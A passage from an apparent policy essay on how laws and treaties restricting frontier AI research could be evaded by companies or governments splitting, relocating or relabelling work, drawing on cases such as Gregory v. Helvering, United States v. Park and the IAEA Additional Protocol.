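A rule based on these cases would protect the seller of a general coding agent unless it promoted the agent for forbidden research. Congress would have to enact that rule, because both decisions concerned copyright. Sellers would soon leave AI research out of their advertisements. Knowing that some customers break the law may not be enough to make a seller liable. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by dealers, because Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the makers took part in those sales.

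Supplier liability also does not cover a frontier company that uses its own agent, which is the most important case. For that company, the law has to restrict the research itself.

### Moving the work or renaming it

A ban on one stage of development gives companies a reason to move the work to an earlier or later one. According to the lawyer's post on LessWrong, the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers putting systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, but not developing them, so a company can still build such a system internally.

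Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before the buyer takes control. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million after the buyers started running parts of the target's business during the wait. An AI statute could similarly treat work done before or after a restricted stage as part of that stage if it serves the same function. Inspectors would find this harder to apply than the merger rule, because a merger has a closing date, whereas a model may keep changing after its release.

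Companies may also present research as a product feature. Suppose a company's agents retrain its customer-service model every night, and it calls this "personalization" while using the results in its next frontier model. Courts in tax cases have looked at substance over labels since at least *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer created a company that existed for less than a week so that she could call a payout part of a corporate reorganization. The Supreme Court held that the transaction was not a reorganization in substance. But according to Steptoe, the *Liberty Global* dissent pointed out that some tax rules deliberately depend on form, and courts apply those as written. An AI statute should therefore state that work is classified by its function, whatever the company calls it. In the example, the inspector would check whether the company used the nightly results in its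 frontier model.

If a company meets an approval rule by appointing someone who approves in name only, the law can hold a senior executive responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning but had the authority to prevent the violation. His fine was only $250, and courts would probably be reluctant to impose a long prison term on the same basis.

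### When a government does the splitting

All these remedies depend on an honest government investigating a company. The government can search offices, demand logs, question the contractor and offer a junior employee immunity. But a treaty party acting in bad faith controls the police and courts that would use these powers in its territory. It could divide a project among ministries and nominally private firms, certify each part as lawful and classify the records as state secrets.

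International law has a counterpart to the aggregation clause. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a series of acts can amount to one breach even if no single act would. The articles also attribute a private group's conduct to a state that directs or controls it. But the country alleging a breach has to prove the facts, usually without access to the logs, and an international court generally needs both countries' consent to hear the case.

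Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and requires governments to declare certain nuclear research even when it involves no nuclear material. But governments can decline to join, and Iran, which had been applying its protocol provisionally, stopped in February 2021.

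A treaty on AI research could avoid disputes over whether separate tasks share a common plan by counting all covered work in a country, or under its control, as that country's work. It would then need a national limit, since a country with several frontier developers would almost immediately exceed a threshold meant for one project. Two governments could still divide a project between them. If both refused to show their logs, the other parties would have to rely on defectors, intelligence, and estimates of chips and electricity use. Those estimates can indicate how much computing a country is doing, but they are of very little use for determining whether twelve tasks belong to one project.
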